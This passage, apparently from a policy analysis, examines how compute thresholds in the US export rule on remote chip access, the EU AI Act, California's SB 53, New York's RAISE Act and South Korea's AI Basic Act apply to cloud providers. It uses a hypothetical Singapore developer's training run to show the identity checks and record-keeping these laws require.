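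A low limit on capacity makes splitting a run much harder. Moving a run from one provider to the next doesn't avoid the November rule, because the cluster is just as large each time. Reaching 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s at 40% utilization, so a developer would have to spread them over at least 43 data centres to stay under the limit. If those data centres worked together on one model, they might well count as linked. But a customer that needs 1,500 chips could split them evenly between two unconnected operators, and neither would see more than 750.

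Most of the remaining uncertainty is about who the customer is. The provider can read the number of chips off the invoice, but several holding companies may obscure where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. Under this rule, a provider therefore spends more effort checking who owns its customers, as a bank's compliance department does, and less on technical monitoring than a threshold in operations would require.

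### The government's case

The Bureau calls the new control a logical extension of existing ones. A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary has needed a licence to receive advanced chips since November 2023, as the Bureau confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). But the same subsidiary could rent identical chips in the same country without a licence. This was because the Bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

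This argument is strong if the aim is to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips, because a developer can train the same model on a rented chip as on one it owns. The Bureau fears that such models could support military and intelligence work, including cyber-espionage and weapons design. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying it closed a gap that China had used for years.

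The rule does not always restrict renting more tightly than buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has, since January 2026, had officials review sales of the H200 and less advanced chips to China itself case by case, instead of presuming that they would refuse them. Buyers in China must also check their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. How far the November rule restricts Chinese developers will depend on how many licences the Bureau grants, which the text does not specify.

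### Objections to the rule

Some of the criticism concerns who wrote the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told the technology site TNW that he had never seen a Bureau rule that the Bureau did not write (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Bureau's staff have the most experience of how exporters read such definitions, and they would usually try to settle questions like those about adding up customers, though the limit is not wrong just because others drafted it.

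Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Department also used a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual advance notice and comment. Acting quickly made some sense, because a long consultation would have given Chinese companies time to sign contracts before the rule took effect. But data centres had to comply with a new numerical limit before anyone outside government could point out problems with it.

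Morrison Foerster raises a more serious legal objection, that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about whether earlier arrangements for remote access were lawful. An operator that relied on the Bureau's published advice of 2009 and 2014 could now worry about liability for services it believed were outside the regulations. This uncertainty may make operators turn away Chinese customers whose rentals are well below 12,000,000 TPP, since losing one contract is less serious than losing their supply of chips, which could happen if they accept the wrong customer.

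China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after the Bureau released the text, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule applies when chips move or change use, so it controls the service a customer buys only indirectly. The Bureau describes its restrictions as applying to overseas data centres, and in the export regulations an "in-country" transfer is one within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips in Virginia therefore appears to need no licence under this rule, because the chips are never exported. The 2024 proposal would have required only a report on that rental, and only if the rental could have led to a large model.

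The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would explicitly allow the Commerce Department to control foreigners' remote access to restricted technology, as it controls exports. The Department could then require a licence for the rental, wherever the chips were, without arguing that a change of customer amounts to a transfer of hardware. It would still have to decide how much computing power triggers the requirement.

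The House of Representatives passed a first version of the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed the current version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate does not appear to have passed it since, and it will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

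## One training run under several laws

A training run hosted by a large cloud provider may fall under several laws, each with its own way of counting compute and its own duties. The table compares the main rules and bills as of early December 2026.

| Rule | What it counts | Number | Who owes the duty | What a cloud provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | All training computation behind a general-purpose model | More than 10^25 | The developer | Nothing |
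| California's SB 53 | The original training run and later changes to the model | More than 10^26 | The developer, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same as SB 53 | More than 10^26 | The developer, if the model has a link to New York | Nothing |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | All training computation, alongside other criteria | At least 10^26 | The developer | Nothing |
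| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills in Congress | Not settled | Not settled | Developers of advanced models | Nothing while they remain bills |
| US export rule of November 2026 | Combined TPP of the chips that serve certain customers | More than 12,000,000 | Whoever exports or transfers the chips | Check who owns its customers, and make sure there is a licence above the limit |

Only the export rule imposes obligations on a provider that merely rents out chips. Under the other laws, the provider's records matter if a regulator or the developer asks for them.

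### The rules behind the table

The EU's number survived this year's amendments: the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* still presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, a year after the veto of SB 1047. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change by the developer. A developer above 10^26 operations must publish a short report when it releases a new model and tell the state about any serious safety incident within 15 days. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of the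 model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The Act covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A provider could therefore bring a customer under the Act by moving some of the customer's training to a data centre in the state. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI.

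South Korea's Act has applied since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Developers above the compute threshold may have to manage risks throughout the system's life, protect users and report to the government, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). A model must also meet other criteria, such as using state-of-the-art technology, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law can apply to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market, as Baker Botts noted of the draft decree.

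According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the three federal bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before a developer releases a model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on the inputs to frontier development. Compute is the most obvious of those inputs, and limiting it would require someone to measure it, so the SAFE AI Act seems the most likely of the three to involve cloud providers.

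Congress is also less likely now to replace the state laws with a single rule. A draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

China does not appear to have a comparable threshold. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments and filings from services offered to the public that could influence opinion, regardless of how much computation was used to train the model.

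### A developer in Singapore

Suppose a developer based in Singapore rents H100s from a US cloud company to train a general-purpose model. The developer trains the model for 60 days in Virginia, then copies it unfinished to Ireland and trains it there for another 30. It plans to sell the finished model in the EU and California. Singapore has relied mainly on voluntary AI frameworks and does not appear to have its own compute threshold.

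In the smaller version of the run, the developer rents 9,750 chips, which perform 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization. The run passes the EU threshold of 10^25 operations around day 30, in Virginia, but the developer's duty to notify the European Commission probably starts earlier. It must do so within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52*. Developers plan these runs carefully and allocate the compute in advance, according to the Act's explanatory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. A developer that commits $63 million to chips, at $3 per chip-hour, presumably knows roughly how large its run will be when it signs the contract. Because this developer is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there before it puts the model on the market.

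The 10^26 thresholds do not apply to a run of this size. The export rule requires a licence only if the developer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Because the rental is about 13 times the TPP limit, the provider has to check where both are headquartered. None of these laws requires anything else of the provider.

At their 16-bit peak, the chips in the smaller run could perform 7.5 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. The run could therefore pass 10^26 only in a faster number format, and even in 8-bit arithmetic it would need 67% utilization. It would pass 10^25 in 16-bit arithmetic at just 13% utilization. If the chips spent the 90 days training one model, and the developer did not start from a model it had already trained elsewhere, the provider can be nearly certain that the model's training compute falls between the two thresholds. The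 provider can't tell from the chips whether the model is general-purpose or where the developer will sell it.

After the model is released, the cloud provider can look for it on the list of systemic-risk models that the Commission must publish. Its absence doesn't prove that the developer broke the law, because the Commission may have accepted an argument for an exemption.

Now suppose the developer rents 39,000 chips for the same 90 days and performs 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The run passes the EU threshold on day 8, in Virginia, and California's threshold around day 75, in Ireland. The developer's duties in Europe stay the same. Under California's SB 53, it becomes a "frontier developer", and it has that status from the start of training if it intends to use that much compute. Unlike New York's law, SB 53 has no clause on geographical reach, but selling the model in California is about as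 clear a link to the state as a foreign company could have.

California's stricter duties apply only to developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A start-up could use investors' money to pay the cost of the chips, about $253 million, while its revenue was far below that threshold. The provider knows the size of the bill but probably not the combined revenue of the customer and its affiliates.

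The RAISE Act would also apply if the developer made the model available in New York after 1 January, and South Korea's Act might apply if the developer entered that market. The provider's only duty would still be the ownership check. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model parameters would not apply, because the November rule formally removed it, as Morrison Foerster explains.

The larger run is harder for the provider to classify. Its 16-bit upper limit is 3 × 10^26, so it would pass 10^26 at 33% utilization, which is ordinary for a large cluster, but not at 30%. Without hardware counters or the customer's figures, the provider could say only that the run may have crossed California's threshold.

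### Different totals for the same run

Even with exact hardware readings, the provider could not use one total for every threshold. Suppose that 3 × 10^25 of the larger run's operations went into generating training data that the developer keeps private. The EU counts those operations, so the run's total under EU rules is 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mention training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes, but not data generation. A lawyer could argue that the total under these state laws is only 9 × 10^25, so neither applies.

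The totals can also differ in the other direction. Repeated forward passes, which the EU leaves out, can raise the number of operations the chips perform from 9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. SB 53 refers to the "quantity of computing power" used and does not specify whether these passes count. If California counted every operation the chips performed, the model would be over the state's threshold. In both cases the counters would show 1.2 × 10^26.

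The laws also differ on modified models. Suppose a second company downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds 5 × 10^25 of its own. Under the Commission's one-third test, the company generally becomes responsible for the new version in the EU, because it added 42% of the original compute. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model. The second company used only 5 × 10^25, so on the most natural reading SB 53 does not cover it.

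New York's definition of a "person" includes a group acting in concert. Two companies that each do half the training under a joint plan could therefore count as one developer, even though their cloud providers would see two customers with separate contracts.

### Different tests of who the customer is

The EU's threshold applies wherever the developer is based, so a provider could ignore a customer's nationality if that were the only rule. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal depended on whether the customer was foreign, and would have required the provider to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer. New York requires the largest private developers to list everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. The export rule depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

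Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 30% of the Singapore developer, and the developer's founders control the rest. The Shenzhen company would appear on both ownership lists, but a 30% stake would probably not make it the ultimate parent, so the export rule would not apply. If the Shenzhen company bought another 30% during the run, it would probably become the ultimate parent. The provider would then be renting 13 or 51 times the TPP limit, depending on the size of the run, to a company under Chinese control. A check at signing would have missed the change. The new ownership would affect only the Irish stage, because the rule does not appear to cover the chips in Virginia.

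If the Singapore developer rented through a Japanese reseller, the provider would invoice the reseller but would still have to check the developer and its parent to comply with the export rule. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes one such arrangement, a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent, a Chinese company, access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips have about 45 times the TPP limit.

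A provider can require its resellers to name their final customers, but resellers may fear that the provider will then approach those customers directly. Tan also expects other governments to resist American checks on data centres in their territory, because the checks lose local operators business and extend US authority abroad. A reseller that finds the questions too burdensome could switch to Chinese chips, although China currently has few to export.

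### Records that one government wants and another protects

Suppose a US agency investigating the Singapore developer asks the cloud company for its records of the Irish stage. An American provider that receives a valid warrant or court order must generally hand over customer records it controls, even if they are stored in Ireland. The Stored Communications Act restricts when it can volunteer those records to a US agency.

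Two EU laws also apply. The first, the Data Act, has applied to cloud services since September 2025. It covers non-personal data held in the EU, which appears to include chip counts, hours and power readings. Cloud providers must prevent a foreign government from obtaining such data where access would conflict with EU law or a member state's law, for example by exposing trade secrets. An international agreement can provide a legal basis for the request. Without one, a provider facing a conflict may comply only if the foreign legal system requires the order to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, and lets a court review objections. The provider must disclose as little as the order permits and must normally tell the customer first.

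An order about one named developer could meet these conditions. A standing rule requiring reports of every large run would have difficulty meeting them, because it would not be specific to anyone. But the Data Act does not prohibit disclosure that does not conflict with EU or national law. A developer that had agreed to the release of its chip count would have little reason to claim the number was a trade secret.

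The other law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects information about living people. It covers the names of a company's staff, the home addresses of its owners and many login records, but not the company's total compute use. A provider can send this personal data abroad in response to a foreign court's order only if the order is based on an international agreement or the transfer has another ground under the GDPR, such as an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately. The developer can consent to the release of its own business figures, but it can't consent on behalf of its employees.

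The legal limits therefore depend partly on where the provider keeps its records. If its billing system is in the United States, the copy there may fall outside the Data Act, which refers to data held in the EU. The provider would still have needed a lawful basis under the GDPR to send the personal details there. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. The European limits may change, since a proposal to amend both the GDPR and the Data Act was still before EU lawmakers in July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

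### Applying the strictest rule everywhere

A provider could try to avoid these distinctions by applying the strictest rule to every customer. Sales staff would need only one procedure, and a customer could move its work from Virginia to Ireland without a new legal review. A mistake about where a customer sold its model would also be less likely to make the provider miss a duty.

No single rule is the strictest in every respect. The EU has the lowest threshold in operations, but the export rule applies to much smaller clusters. Disclosure is a bigger problem, because a provider that sent every government the most detailed report any of them wanted would risk breaking the European limits on releasing those records.

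The approach works better for identity checks than for reports. Asking every customer with more than a few hundred chips for its ultimate parent costs little compared with the rental, and the provider already needs the answer for the export rule. Applying the EU threshold to every report would cost more. A run needs a tenth as many chips to reach 10^25 operations as to reach 10^26 in the same time, so the provider would report many more customers that had no legal duty. Some would move to a competitor that asked for less.

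### Keeping one record and deciding separately

The provider could instead collect one set of facts about each large rental and apply each law to it separately. For the Singapore developer, the record would contain:

- the number and type of chips, and the dates at each site
- measured utilization and number format, where the provider can read them
- the final customer, its ultimate parent and any reseller
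- the developer's own statement of what it trained, including earlier training elsewhere and private data generation

The provider should record these as raw facts rather than as a single total. If California decided that repeated forward passes counted, the provider could recalculate from the same record. This is useful because the Commission can change the EU threshold without new legislation, and SB 53 requires a review of California's definitions every year. The provider could also store personal details separately from chip data, so that it could answer questions about capacity without disclosing anyone's name.

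This approach also has drawbacks for the provider. A detailed file can attract court orders and spies that a simple invoice would not. It can also be evidence of what the provider knew. If the file shows that a customer has a parent company in Shenzhen, the provider can hardly tell the Commerce Department that it was unaware of this. Leaving the parent company out would not help much, because deliberately avoiding the question is no defence. The GDPR also limits what the provider can collect, since a company needs a present purpose for holding personal data and cannot keep it merely because a future law might require it. And a provider with a few thousand chips may not be able to afford lawyers in four jurisdictions.

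The most practical course for a large provider is still to keep one record of each training run, decide separately what each law requires, and apply the strictest identity check to every big rental. The provider can start without waiting for any government, and can give each authority only the information that authority may lawfully have.

### Agreeing on definitions while thresholds differ

Governments could make the provider's work easier by agreeing on what to count, even if they kept different thresholds. The provider or the developer would then calculate one total and compare it with 10^25 in Europe and 10^26 in California. New York has shown that such agreement is possible by adopting California's definition. Both states also let a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved, although New York still requires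 a copy of the report. Governments could similarly let a developer use one approved compute calculation in several places.

California could soon move in this direction. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027, taking into account international standards and whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. In the EU, a technical standard would be a natural place for a shared counting method, but the Commission had not requested any standards on general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament updates. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Brussels is also interested in a global AI deal after the US midterms, though such a deal may not cover anything as technical as repeated forward passes.

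A shared definition could take years to negotiate, and providers have other reasons to be wary of one. If it followed the EU's approach, it would still depend on facts that only the developer knows, such as whether synthetic data stayed private. If it relied on chips and hours so that outsiders could check it, lawmakers might well ask cloud providers to do the checking. A shared definition also would not replace the export rule, which exists to limit how much computing power Chinese companies can use, whatever they do with it.
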